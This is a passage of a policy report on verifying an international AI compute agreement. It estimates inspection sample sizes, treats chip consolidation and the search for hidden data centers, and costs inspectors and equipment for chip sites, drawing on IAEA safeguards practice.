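Suppose inspectors visit 45 random sites and ask to see one randomly chosen chip at each. If 5 percent of all chips are missing, each request has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the overall chance of detection is 90 percent, whether the missing chips come from a few sites or all of them. Checking more chips per visit makes taking a few chips from every site much riskier. With 20 chips checked per visit, a site missing 5 percent of its chips is caught 64 percent of the time, and three visits raise the chance to 95 percent. A well-informed cheater would therefore empty whole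 sites, which is the case the visit formula covers.

A site of 1,000 chips loses four or five a year to ordinary failures, too few to hide 50 missing chips. But with a goal quantity of 1,000, the cheater needs only one chip from each site, and any operator could pass that off as broken. Inspectors would have to check about 2,300 serial numbers in all, or about 51 on each of 45 visits, and ask to see every broken chip.

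### Visits that find nothing wrong at an empty site

Inspectors who visit a site with a violation may not recognize it. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of recognizing the defect, and inspectors must do both to detect a violation. If they recognize the violation on only half of their visits to such sites, they need about 90 visits instead of 45. If they recognize it 80 percent of the time, they need about 56.

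Imperfect inspection is a bigger problem when there are only a few sites. If one of ten hubs cheats and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of recognizing the violation on each visit, visiting all ten gives them only a 50 percent chance of detection. They would need four full rounds, or 40 visits, to get above 90 percent. If 50 of 1,000 sites cheat, inspectors who miss a violation at one site can still catch one at the other 49. Resident inspectors can partly offset this disadvantage of hubs because they see the same halls every day.

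Both calculations assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. But inspectors may all use the same method, and if they do, a dummy server that deceives one team will probably deceive the next. If the cheater has a 30 percent chance of having a fake that works against every team, the detection probability can't exceed 70 percent, no matter how many visits the inspectorate makes. The inspectorate would do better to change methods between visits, for example by reading labels at one site and testing secret keys at another.

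### Chips that arrive before the inspectors

The formula also assumes that an empty site is still empty when the inspectors arrive. An operator that moves servers ahead of the inspectors, as in the previous section, could pass any number of visits made one after another with a reserve of only 1,000 genuine chips. The IAEA's glossary lists such "borrowing" as a standard way to conceal a diversion.

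The International Atomic Energy Agency's usual notice periods would leave time to move chips between sites before inspectors arrive. A few trucks could carry a thousand chips to a neighboring site within a day. Under its model safeguards agreement, the agency gives a state at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, and a week's notice otherwise. The agreement also allows the agency to make some routine inspections without notice.

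Simultaneous visits make borrowing harder, but they have to cover many sites. Suppose the cheater has emptied 50 of 1,000 sites and keeps enough genuine chips to refill two of them before inspectors arrive. A simultaneous visit to 44 sites then catches the cheater only if at least three of those sites were emptied. The chance of that is 38 percent, compared with 90 percent if the cheater couldn't refill any. To restore the 90 percent chance, inspectors would have to visit about 100 sites at once. The number of extra visits depends on how many chips the cheater can move and how fast, so shortening the notice period may be cheaper than sending more teams.

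At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can instead combine random, short-notice inspections with a "mailbox", where the operator regularly deposits declarations of what it has and what it has moved. Because the operator doesn't know when inspectors will come to check the declarations, it can't adjust them to fit the visit. A chip site could deposit a daily list of the serial numbers in each rack. An operator that borrowed chips from another site would then have to declare them at both sites on the same day or explain a sudden transfer.

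### Hubs and small sites under one agreement

Real sites differ in size, and a cheater can exploit that. Suppose half of the million chips are in 10 hubs of 50,000 and the other half are in 1,000 small sites of 500. The average site holds about 990 chips, so the formula for equal sites gives about 45 visits. But a cheater can get the whole goal quantity by emptying one hub, and 45 random visits among the 1,010 sites would have only a 4.5 percent chance of including that hub.

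Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem, because fuel assemblies of one type differ little, while the largest AI chip site may hold thousands of times as many chips as the smallest. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the IAEA's formula assumes items of equal weight, which is generally not quite true, and show how to adjust the sample. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models an operator who empties as few items as possible.

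The simplest solution is to treat hubs separately and station permanent inspectors at all ten. If these inspectors prevent large removals, fewer visits are needed elsewhere, because the cheater must get its 50,000 chips by emptying 100 of the 1,000 small sites. Random visits to 22 small sites are then enough for a 90 percent chance of detection.

Alternatively, inspectors can draw random serial numbers from the national register and go wherever those chips are supposed to be. A hub with 50,000 chips is then 100 times as likely to be selected as a site with 500. Each draw has a 5 percent chance of selecting a missing chip, whichever sites the cheater has emptied.

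*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies this kind of sampling to ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, or roughly 19,000 every 30 days. The sample is so large because such a run needs fewer than 1,300 of the ten million chips for a month.

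The number of sites doesn't appear in that calculation, but it affects how much inspectors travel. If the ten million chips were split evenly among 100 hubs, inspectors would visit all 100 every month to check their sample of 19,000. If the chips were split evenly among 10,000 sites, the sample would be spread over about 8,500 of them. As an alternative, the paper suggests shipping the selected chips to a neutral inspection center, and it assumes that one inspector there could check at least 1,000 a year. At that rate, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

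Shipping would disrupt operators only slightly. If each selected chip takes a whole eight-chip server out of service for a week, operators lose about 0.4 percent of total computing capacity. But trucks would carry servers away from sites all year, which would make it harder to notice a truck taking servers to an unauthorized destination. Inspectors would have to seal each shipment and match it to a request.

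### Chips that stay in place but do forbidden work

If a cheater misuses chips without moving them, checking serial numbers won't reveal it, so visits help only if inspectors can find other evidence. The IAEA takes account of how long the evidence of an event lasts. Suppose a cheater uses 50 of the 1,000 sites for a 23-day training run that leaves no trace once it ends. If inspectors spread 44 random visits evenly over the year, about three fall within those 23 days. Their chance of visiting at least one of the 50 sites during the run is about 13 percent, compared with 90 percent if chips were missing from those sites all year.

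*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to make the evidence last. At random moments, every ten days on average, each chip would take a snapshot of its part of the model it is training. It would save a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot where the owner can't alter it. When inspectors later examine the chip, they would read the fingerprints and ask the owner for the training records that account for them. One chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose the run, so the sampling formula also works for misuse. A chip that takes part for 30 days has about a 95 percent chance of holding at least one fingerprint.

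The method reliably detects only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot from the permitted first half doesn't show a violation. It also depends on chip software that nobody has deployed for this purpose, and an owner with unlimited access to a chip might disable it. The paper assumes physical inspection would reveal such tampering, since most attacks on the hardware would damage it visibly. A harder problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, which the software can't yet reliably distinguish from training. The paper would exempt some chips until the software can do so, and the sample gives no assurance about those chips. For now, the visit numbers in this section therefore apply mainly to missing chips.

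### Repeating the sample

The discussion so far assumes that inspectors make one round of visits to find the violation. If the agreement requires detection within a month, they have to repeat the round every month, because a cheater may remove chips the day after the last team leaves. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time" and treats detection after it as a failure of the agreement.

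The table returns to one million chips in equal sites, a goal quantity of 50,000 and a 90 percent detection probability in each round.

| Longest allowed delay | Visits a year, 10 hubs | Visits a year, 1,000 sites | Visits a year, 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 44 | 45 |
| 3 months | 36 | 176 | 180 |
| 1 month | 108 | 528 | 540 |
| 2 weeks | 234 | 1,144 | 1,170 |
| 1 week | 468 | 2,288 | 2,340 |

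Monthly inspection rounds are too slow to find the missing 50,000 chips before those chips complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 23 days. Rounds every two weeks would take about 1,150 visits a year, a little over a third of the 3,136 visits the IAEA made worldwide in 2023. Going from 1,000 sites to 10,000 adds only 26 visits a year.

A stricter limit quickly makes this impractical. With 1,000 sites, a goal quantity of 1,000 chips and a detection time of 12 days, the inspectorate would need about 900 visits every 12 days. That is about 27,000 a year, nearly nine times the IAEA's total. With 10,000 sites, it would need more than 60,000 a year. Sensors would have to provide the fast warning instead, and visits would mainly confirm that nobody had tampered with them. The visits could then be much rarer, because defeating the sensors at many sites takes preparation and leaves traces that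 last longer than 12 days.

Repeated rounds also give inspectors more than one chance to find a lasting gap. If they visit only 14 of the 1,000 sites each month, their chance of finding it is about 50 percent after one month, 75 percent after two and 94 percent after four. With about a third as many visits as the full monthly program, this schedule would put a cheater that needs the chips for half a year at nearly the same risk. A cheater that needs them for only three weeks would face a clearly lower risk than under the full program.

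### When the risk of being caught is enough

A detection probability of 90 percent is a convention, and a lower one may be enough to deter a state from cheating. Mathematicians study this question with inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources and an opponent who may break the rules and tries to avoid being caught. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s.

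The central result is simple. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. If it cheats without detection, it gains G, and if inspectors catch it, it pays a penalty P. With detection probability p, cheating brings an average of (1 − p) × G − p × P. The state does better by complying when the expected penalty p × P exceeds the expected gain (1 − p) × G, which means

p > G / (G + P).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for the chance of escaping detection. For 1,000 equal sites, 50 of them empty, the condition gives the following numbers of visits.

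| Gain compared with penalty | Detection probability that deters | Visits per round |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of the penalty | above 10% | 3 |
| Equal to the penalty | above 50% | 14 |
| 9 times the penalty | above 90% | 44 |
| 99 times the penalty | above 99% | 86 |

Three visits per round would deter a state that has little to gain and much to lose, but even 86 visits might not deter one that expects a secret training run to give it a decisive military advantage. Doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving the gain, so a credible threat of sanctions can replace some inspections. It can't replace all of them, because a penalty can't deter a state that has no chance of being caught.

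Nobody can measure G and P for a real government. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate questions that depend only on technical quantities, such as how to detect a violation as early as possible, from the question of deterrence, which also depends on political values. The IAEA, in its glossary, also calls deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects better detection to deter more. The formula is therefore better for comparing inspection plans than for deciding whether one is sufficient.

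#### Why the visits have to be unpredictable

In the formula, p is the probability from the cheater's point of view. If an operator knows that inspectors will come in March, its chance of being caught in April is zero, even if the inspectorate visits every site once a year. Random visits maintain some risk of being caught every month, and the IAEA has used them to reduce the number of days inspectors spend in the field.

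Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare once the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking one trip in 20 would be enough. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas in the model they would cover it exactly. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before any checks began. Chip inspectors who always flew in through the same airport would have a similar problem.

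Operators can also count visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the other side sees each inspection and can violate the rules at most once. The inspector's best strategy at any point depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. If a site gets exactly three visits a year, in three randomly chosen months, then in three years out of four all the visits will happen before December, and the operator will know that no inspector is coming that month.

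An inspectorate can avoid this by drawing sites anew each month, including those it has just visited. If each site has a one-in-four chance every month, it still averages three visits a year, but the operator can't use past visits to predict the next one. In this example, about 3 percent of sites will go a whole year without a visit. The total workload can stay the same because the inspectorate draws the same number of sites each month.

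#### False accusations and published rules

Inspectors sometimes suspect an honest operator. If every state complies, visits produce only these false alarms, which embarrass both sides, so the inspectorate is tempted to stop visiting. Once it stops, states again have an incentive to cheat. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, full compliance isn't a stable outcome as long as the inspectorate decides each time whether to verify.

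Compliance becomes stable if the inspectorate credibly commits in advance to verifying every time with an announced false alarm rate. For chips, the parties to the agreement could publish how many sites inspectors will visit each month and how many missing chips will trigger an investigation, and keep only the addresses and dates secret. The commitment would be less believable if governments could cut the inspection budget after a few quiet years.

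Reviewing sensor data has one advantage over visits in these games: the operator sees every visit, but it can't see which days of camera footage a reviewer examines. If the cameras record all the time, the inspectorate can review a random part of the footage without the operator being able to count the reviews.

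## Does limiting the number of sites save effort, or move it to finding hidden ones?

Inspectors draw their samples from a list of declared sites, so sampling can't find a site that isn't on the list. A treaty could reduce the work at declared sites by limiting how many there are, but owners who don't want to move their chips into an approved building would then have a reason to hide them. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains such a limit. The institute wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks.

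### What the draft requires

Within 120 days of the draft agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. States could not keep chips in "so many different locations that it is infeasible to monitor all locations". The draft doesn't set a maximum number of sites, but the technical body that coordinates inspections could require further consolidation. The number of sites allowed would therefore depend partly on how many inspectors the inspectorate can afford.

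Large data centers could mostly stay where they are, under their present owners. Those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become monitored facilities if they can be secured. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To encourage cooperation, governments could buy the chips or subsidize electricity at the new location. The US government could also take property for public use if it paid compensation.

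Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors need physical access to a chip to verify what it does, so they have to know where it is. The researchers don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. For now, they see centralization as the only feasible option short of destroying all existing chips. Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a state persists in violating the agreement.

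### What consolidation saves and costs

Suppose a country has 180,000 chips in eight hubs and another 20,000 in 200 clusters of 100. Moving the small clusters into the hubs would eliminate 96 percent of the sites but relocate only 10 percent of the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the vast majority of real chips are also in relatively few facilities.

If each small site costs $100,000 a year for equipment and staff, plus $50,000 for an annual visit, closing all 200 saves $30 million a year. If inspectors would otherwise have visited only a random sample of 40 sites, enough for a 90 percent chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips, the saving is about $22 million. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

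The moves also need supervision. Having two inspectors spend three days on each of the 200 moves would take 1,200 days in the field, or about 8 percent of the IAEA's worldwide total for 2023. Because the state has to announce every move 14 days ahead, all of them would fall within the remaining 106 days, almost two a day. Each move also gives someone a chance to divert chips on the way.

Moving 20,000 chips to the hubs would also require 20 megawatts of new capacity, at one kilowatt per chip including cooling, unless the hubs have room to spare. At an assumed $10 million per megawatt, this would cost $200 million, or about seven years of the $30 million annual saving. The owners or their government would pay for the construction, although the saving would go to the inspectorate. Scher and colleagues expect that locating large data centers could take days or weeks, but that centralizing chips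 could take longer if new capacity is needed. Owners might have to keep their chips switched off in storage until then.

Searching for hidden chips adds work, but consolidation causes only part of it. Even if the agreement let every cluster stay in place, inspectors would still have to look for undeclared ones. How much they have to search depends mostly on the size of the smallest cluster the agreement covers. Consolidation makes the search harder by giving owners a reason to hide chips they might have declared if they could have kept them in place. It also makes the search easier in one way, because when a country has only eight approved addresses, any delivery of AI servers to another address is suspicious.

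### Which hidden sites can be found

Scher and colleagues assessed how hard clusters are to find and calculated how long each would need for a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table combines these results, and its power figures assume one kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
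| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kW | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | Challenging |

The largest sites give off a lot of heat and need substations and transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and electricity data as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more chips. Satellite images are only somewhat useful for finding clusters of 1,000, and neither method helps with clusters of 100. One chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so 100 chips use about as much as 100 homes.

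A state can also hide a larger site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* how it could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant so that its power use doesn't appear on the grid. They add that satellites and energy monitoring have important limits when a developer spreads its computing over several smaller sites. For example, ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each have the same capacity as one site of 10,000 but would be much harder to see from above.

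For small clusters, inspectors have to look for missing chips instead of suspicious buildings. They can compare manufacturers' sales records with the register of declared chips, monitor the black market and repair shops, and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues rate sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors even for clusters of 16 chips. The operators of a hidden project could buy chips through shell companies or use older ones, as Wasil and colleagues point out, but they would still need technicians and suppliers who might reveal it.

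Records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. If manufacturers have sold five million chips and inspectors can't account for 1 percent of them, 50,000 are missing, which is 50 times a goal quantity of 1,000. The real gap could be larger, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. An agreement that included China might bring many of these chips onto the register, but the tenfold range in the estimate shows how unsure outsiders are of their number.

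The search could also get harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 110 in two years, and clusters that small are quite difficult for inspectors to find. This is one reason their draft also restricts research.

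### How much searching the IAEA does

In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret nuclear program alongside the one it had declared. In 1997, states began adopting the additional protocol, which gave the IAEA wider powers, including complementary access.

Complementary access accounted for only 136 of the IAEA's 3,136 visits in 2023, or about 4 percent. Those visits took about 620 field days if each was as long as the average visit. The IAEA also bought 1,768 satellite images that year, about nine for each state with a safeguards agreement. Not all of this effort went into searching for hidden sites, because the protocol also covers other buildings at declared nuclear sites. The agency also uses images to plan inspections, to check what states have declared, and in emergencies such as the 2011 Fukushima accident.

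The IAEA looks for undeclared activities mainly by combining field visits, known as complementary access, with work at headquarters and regional offices, where analysts collect and check information about each state. With help from outside experts, the agency has defined a model undeclared facility and estimated how long it would take to process enough material for a bomb. Analysts use the model to judge how quickly a state could do this in secret and therefore how intensively to look. A chip inspectorate could do the same with a model hidden data center, based on the times in the table.

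Even so, it takes a long time to conclude that a state has no undeclared activities. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), addressed to the IAEA's board, the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the same powers. Inspectors can also spend years on a single suspicion. In 2019, the IAEA identified questions about possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. It gained access to three of four undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020, and was still reporting on the case in March 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

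A search for AI chips would probably require more visits than the IAEA's search for nuclear work. Nuclear work can leave particles that inspectors find in environmental samples, and the IAEA collected 600 such samples in 2023. A server hall leaves no comparable trace once the servers are gone, and many legal businesses could use the same power and cooling. Each visit could be short, though, because anyone inside a large data center can immediately see what it is.

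The number of suspect buildings rises quickly as the clusters get smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000 buildings that draw at least 10 megawatts, 20,000 that draw at least 1 megawatt and 200,000 that draw at least 100 kilowatts. If analysts can rule out 99 percent of them from their desks and each remaining building takes four field days, including travel, the search requires:

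| Smallest cluster sought | Suspect buildings | Field days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000 chips | 200 | 800 |
| 100 chips | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The last figure, for one search of one country, is more than half the IAEA's yearly total. No inspectorate would look for 100 chips this way if sales records or informants could narrow the list. But the example shows why searching for small clusters could easily take more effort than consolidation saves, while searching for large ones would add little.

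Much of the expense of finding hidden sites wouldn't appear in the inspectorate's budget because national intelligence services would do the work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. Ten prohibited interference with such national monitoring and seven prohibited concealment, but all of these were in agreements between two states, so a worldwide AI agreement with such clauses would be new.

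### Deadlines that leave time to hide

Finding small clusters takes longer, so Scher and colleagues consider staged deadlines. In one example, states have 10 days to declare and centralize data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This would give intelligence services time to expand their search. They compare this approach to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests but left out underground ones because they were hard to detect.

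Their more detailed schedule starts monitoring clusters above 10,000 on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10, and above 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters above 16 follow within two years, which conflicts with the 120-day limit in the treaty text. The dates roughly match the time the smallest cluster in each group would need for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

However, the deadlines are far too late for the largest clusters in each group. Monitoring of a cluster of just under 10,000 chips may not start until day 10, but a prohibited run there takes little more than a day, so the cluster could complete eight before then. A cluster of just under 1,000 chips could also complete eight by its deadline of day 100. Basing each group's deadline on its largest cluster would prevent this, but inspectors would then have about a day to reach clusters of 1,000 chips and 12 days to reach those of 100.

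Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. A hundred days is long enough to move 900 chips, or about 113 servers. The detailed schedule limits this risk by requiring owners to report every covered cluster to their own government on day 1, even if monitoring starts later, so an owner who wants to hide chips must break the rules immediately. This helps against private owners but not against a government that wants to hide its own chips.

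Such a government could also start long before day 1, since it would know about the agreement from the negotiations. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to track large clusters before the agreement takes effect. They think large secret government data centers probably don't exist yet but could appear as governments recognize what is at stake. An early count of chips, even an incomplete one, might do more to prevent hiding than a shorter deadline would.

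### Fewer inspections instead of fewer sites

Other researchers would save effort by not inspecting most sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency that would inspect only the largest clusters. Its inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Belfield wants to limit inspections because they are politically contentious and could expose trade secrets. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons.

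Belfield can accept fewer inspections mainly because he is concerned with much larger training runs. His proposal builds on existing rules that apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the rates in the table, 1,000 chips would take more than three years to complete such a run, and 10,000 would take about four months. Leaving clusters of 1,000 uninspected is therefore reasonable under his threshold, but not under a limit of 10²⁴. He also expects the threshold to rise, whereas Scher and his coauthors worry that it may have to fall. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers became better at training across several sites.

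Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who work with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, would put remote monitoring first and visits second, without limiting the number of sites. Their monitoring network would use data on electricity, exports and cloud services, as well as information that operators volunteer. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. They note that states have not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. The automatic trigger would remove that obstacle, but it would also send inspectors out on false alarms. Power data can't reveal a cluster of 100 chips, so the network would have to rely on export records and other sources to find one.

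Secure devices on the chips could eventually make consolidation unnecessary by letting inspectors remotely check where the chips are and how they are used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, although less secure ones might be available within months. They are optimistic that fitting them to existing chips would take another one to two years, for a total of three to seven. The new buildings in the example above would take about seven years to pay for themselves, so the devices might arrive before then. But hidden chips would still have to be found before technicians could fit devices to them.

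Dispersing chips may also be worthwhile even if inspections cost more, because it could slow a state that expels inspectors. With a hub of 100,000 chips, such a state could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours and one of 10²⁶ in 12 days. If the same chips were in 1,000 sites of 100 with slow outside connections, the state would first have to bring 12,500 servers together or build fast links between them. That could take weeks or months, and other governments might notice in time to respond. Inspectors can also lose access because of war, as in Iran, where the IAEA stopped all field verification in February 2026 and by early June had resumed inspections at only one declared nuclear facility. Scher and colleagues also worry that a state with AI chips could act quickly, but they favor concentration because it makes the chips easier to watch and disable. Their draft also requires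 a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to surrender its clusters or make them permanently inoperable, but a state that had just expelled inspectors would be unlikely to comply. Dispersal therefore adds the most delay if other governments are unwilling to disable a hub and training across distant sites remains inefficient. If developers can train across many sites with little loss, as Harack and colleagues assume, dispersal adds very little delay for the extra inspection cost.

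## What would staff and equipment cost for tens, hundreds or thousands of sites?

The cost of an inspectorate depends first on how many places hold AI chips, and nobody has a complete count. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a public list of large AI data centers, whose size it estimates from satellite images, building permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, the list covered 99 data centers whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts. These were the five largest:

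| Data center | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Together, they had about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. The world's total stock is less certain. *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, total sales would have reached about 41 million by the end of September 2026. If installation takes three months, most of these chips would be running by the end of 2026.

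The list of data centers leads to a similar number. The five largest have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the list's 15.7 gigawatts would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which implies a world total of about 38 million. Both calculations rely on the same sales data, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic. The estimates below use 40 million.

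That figure could easily be wrong by several million. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The database leaves out smaller chip makers and doesn't subtract retired chips. The interval for the list's share of world capacity runs from 30 to 78 percent.

### Where the other chips are

Just over half of the stock, about 22 million H100-equivalents, is in data centers that aren't on the list. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI generally includes a US site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts when complete. It also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. The unlisted chips would fill about 200 sites of just under 100 megawatts each, or 11,000 sites of 2,000 chips each.

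Other counts don't narrow this range much. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) gives 696 data centers operated by neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, but these data centers also run ordinary computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions a separate database of more than 500 clusters and supercomputers. The two counts may overlap, and neither includes every company or university with a few racks of its own.

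In a table Epoch AI published in June 2026, the 20 largest sites had about 6.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-June, roughly a quarter of the chips then installed. The twentieth had about 140,000, far more than a hub needs to justify permanent inspectors. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An inspectorate could therefore cover most of the world's chips by agreeing with five companies on inventory formats and access rules. Dealing with the many owners of the rest would take more work, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owners of a significant minority of chips only as "Other".

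The number of sites on a list also depends on how its compilers define a site. Epoch AI counts buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. Inspectors would have to staff every separately fenced part, so one listed data center could need several gate posts.

### One million chips in 20, 500 or 5,000 places

Suppose an agreement covers one million chips, each equal to one H100, in 20 hubs of 50,000, 500 sites of 2,000, or 5,000 sites of 200. One million chips is a fortieth of the world's stock, but it is close to the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million because it also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users rent abroad.

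The goal quantity is 50,000 chips, or 5 percent of the total. A cheater can get that many by emptying one hub, or 25 of the 500 sites, or 250 of the 5,000 sites. All staff numbers and prices below are illustrative.

Inspectors staff four posts at each hub day and night. Each post takes about five people, so a hub needs about 20 inspectors and 20 hubs need about 400. Twenty is a small team for a hub of 50,000 chips, since the earlier estimate was 21 people for a hub of 20,000 chips and 47 for one of 100,000.

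At the smaller sites, a visit takes four field days, for instance two inspectors for two days. Each inspector does 100 field days a year, twice the IAEA's average, which assumes regional offices close to the sites. The 5,000 small sites then need very different numbers of inspectors, depending on what the inspections have to achieve:

- One visit a year to every site takes 20,000 field days, or 200 inspectors.
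- A monthly random sample with a 90 percent chance of finding a loss of 5 percent of all chips takes 45 visits a month, or 22 inspectors.
- A 90 percent chance each month of finding a loss at any single site takes 4,500 visits a month, or 2,160 inspectors.
- One post at every site, staffed day and night, takes 25,000 inspectors.

### What a visit and a resident inspector cost

The IAEA's safeguards budget came to about €11,300 per field day in 2023, or roughly $12,000 at that year's exchange rate. At that rate, a four-day visit costs $48,000. This probably overstates the cost of an additional visit, because it includes all the agency's supporting work. An inspector who earns $130,000 a year and does 100 field days is paid $5,200 for a four-day visit. Adding $3,000 for two people's travel brings the cost to about $8,200, or one sixth of the IAEA-based figure. An inspectorate that quickly added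 visits would pay an amount between the two figures for each one, because only some headquarters work grows with the number of visits.

The IAEA's figure fits resident inspectors much less well. A resident who works 1,700 hours a year covers about 212 eight-hour shifts. At $12,000 per shift, one resident would cost $2.5 million a year and the 400 at the hubs just over $1 billion. But residents don't fly in for every shift, and a quiet night shift at a gate produces hardly any samples or images for analysts to evaluate.

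The American portal at Votkinsk is a better basis for estimating staff costs. It cost $25 million to $50 million a year in today's money and required about 60 paid staff, or $400,000 to $800,000 per person. This report uses the low end, $400,000, to cover pay, housing, training and supervision. At that rate, the residents at one hub cost $8 million a year and those at all 20 hubs cost $160 million.

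Specialists' pay could raise this noticeably. If three of the 20 people at each hub are workload reviewers who earn $500,000 instead of $130,000, the 20 hubs cost another $22 million a year. If the reviewers earn $3 million each, they would add $172 million a year and more than double the cost of staff.

### What the equipment costs

Some equipment serves a whole site and some is attached to the chips. For cameras, seals, door sensors and meters, the IAEA's average of about €4,700 per item suggests a price of $5,000. Suppose a hub has 500 such instruments, a site of 2,000 chips has 20, and a site of 200 chips has 10. If they last ten years, and if installation, data lines and upkeep cost as much again as the instruments, the result is:

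| | 20 hubs | 500 sites | 5,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments in all | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Purchase price | $50 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Yearly cost per site | $500,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly cost in all | $10 million | $10 million | $50 million |

The smallest sites together need more instruments because even a room with 25 servers has a door, a power supply and a network connection to monitor. Monitoring 5,000 small sites with a fortieth of the world's AI chips between them would take nearly as many instruments as the IAEA has pieces of equipment of all kinds.

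Tamper-proof enclosures for the servers cost the same in all three cases because the number of servers doesn't change. Any price for them is a guess. If an enclosure for an eight-chip server costs $2,000 and lasts five years, it costs $50 per chip per year. One million chips need 125,000 enclosures, which cost $250 million to buy, or $50 million a year. Central services, such as the chip register and the servers that check locations, add $10 million a year.

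### What the money buys

These assumptions give the following totals. The column headed "loss" shows the smallest loss that the regime is designed to find.

| Regime for one million chips | Inspectors | Equipment, $ million a year | Total, $ million a year | Loss | Detection probability | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hubs, 18 visits a month | 9 | 60 | 80 | 50,000 chips | 90% | 1 month |
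| 20 hubs, four permanent posts each | 400 | 60 | 230 | 50,000 chips | High, no formula | Hours to days |
| 500 sites, 43 visits a month | 21 | 60 | 95 | 50,000 chips | 90% | 1 month |
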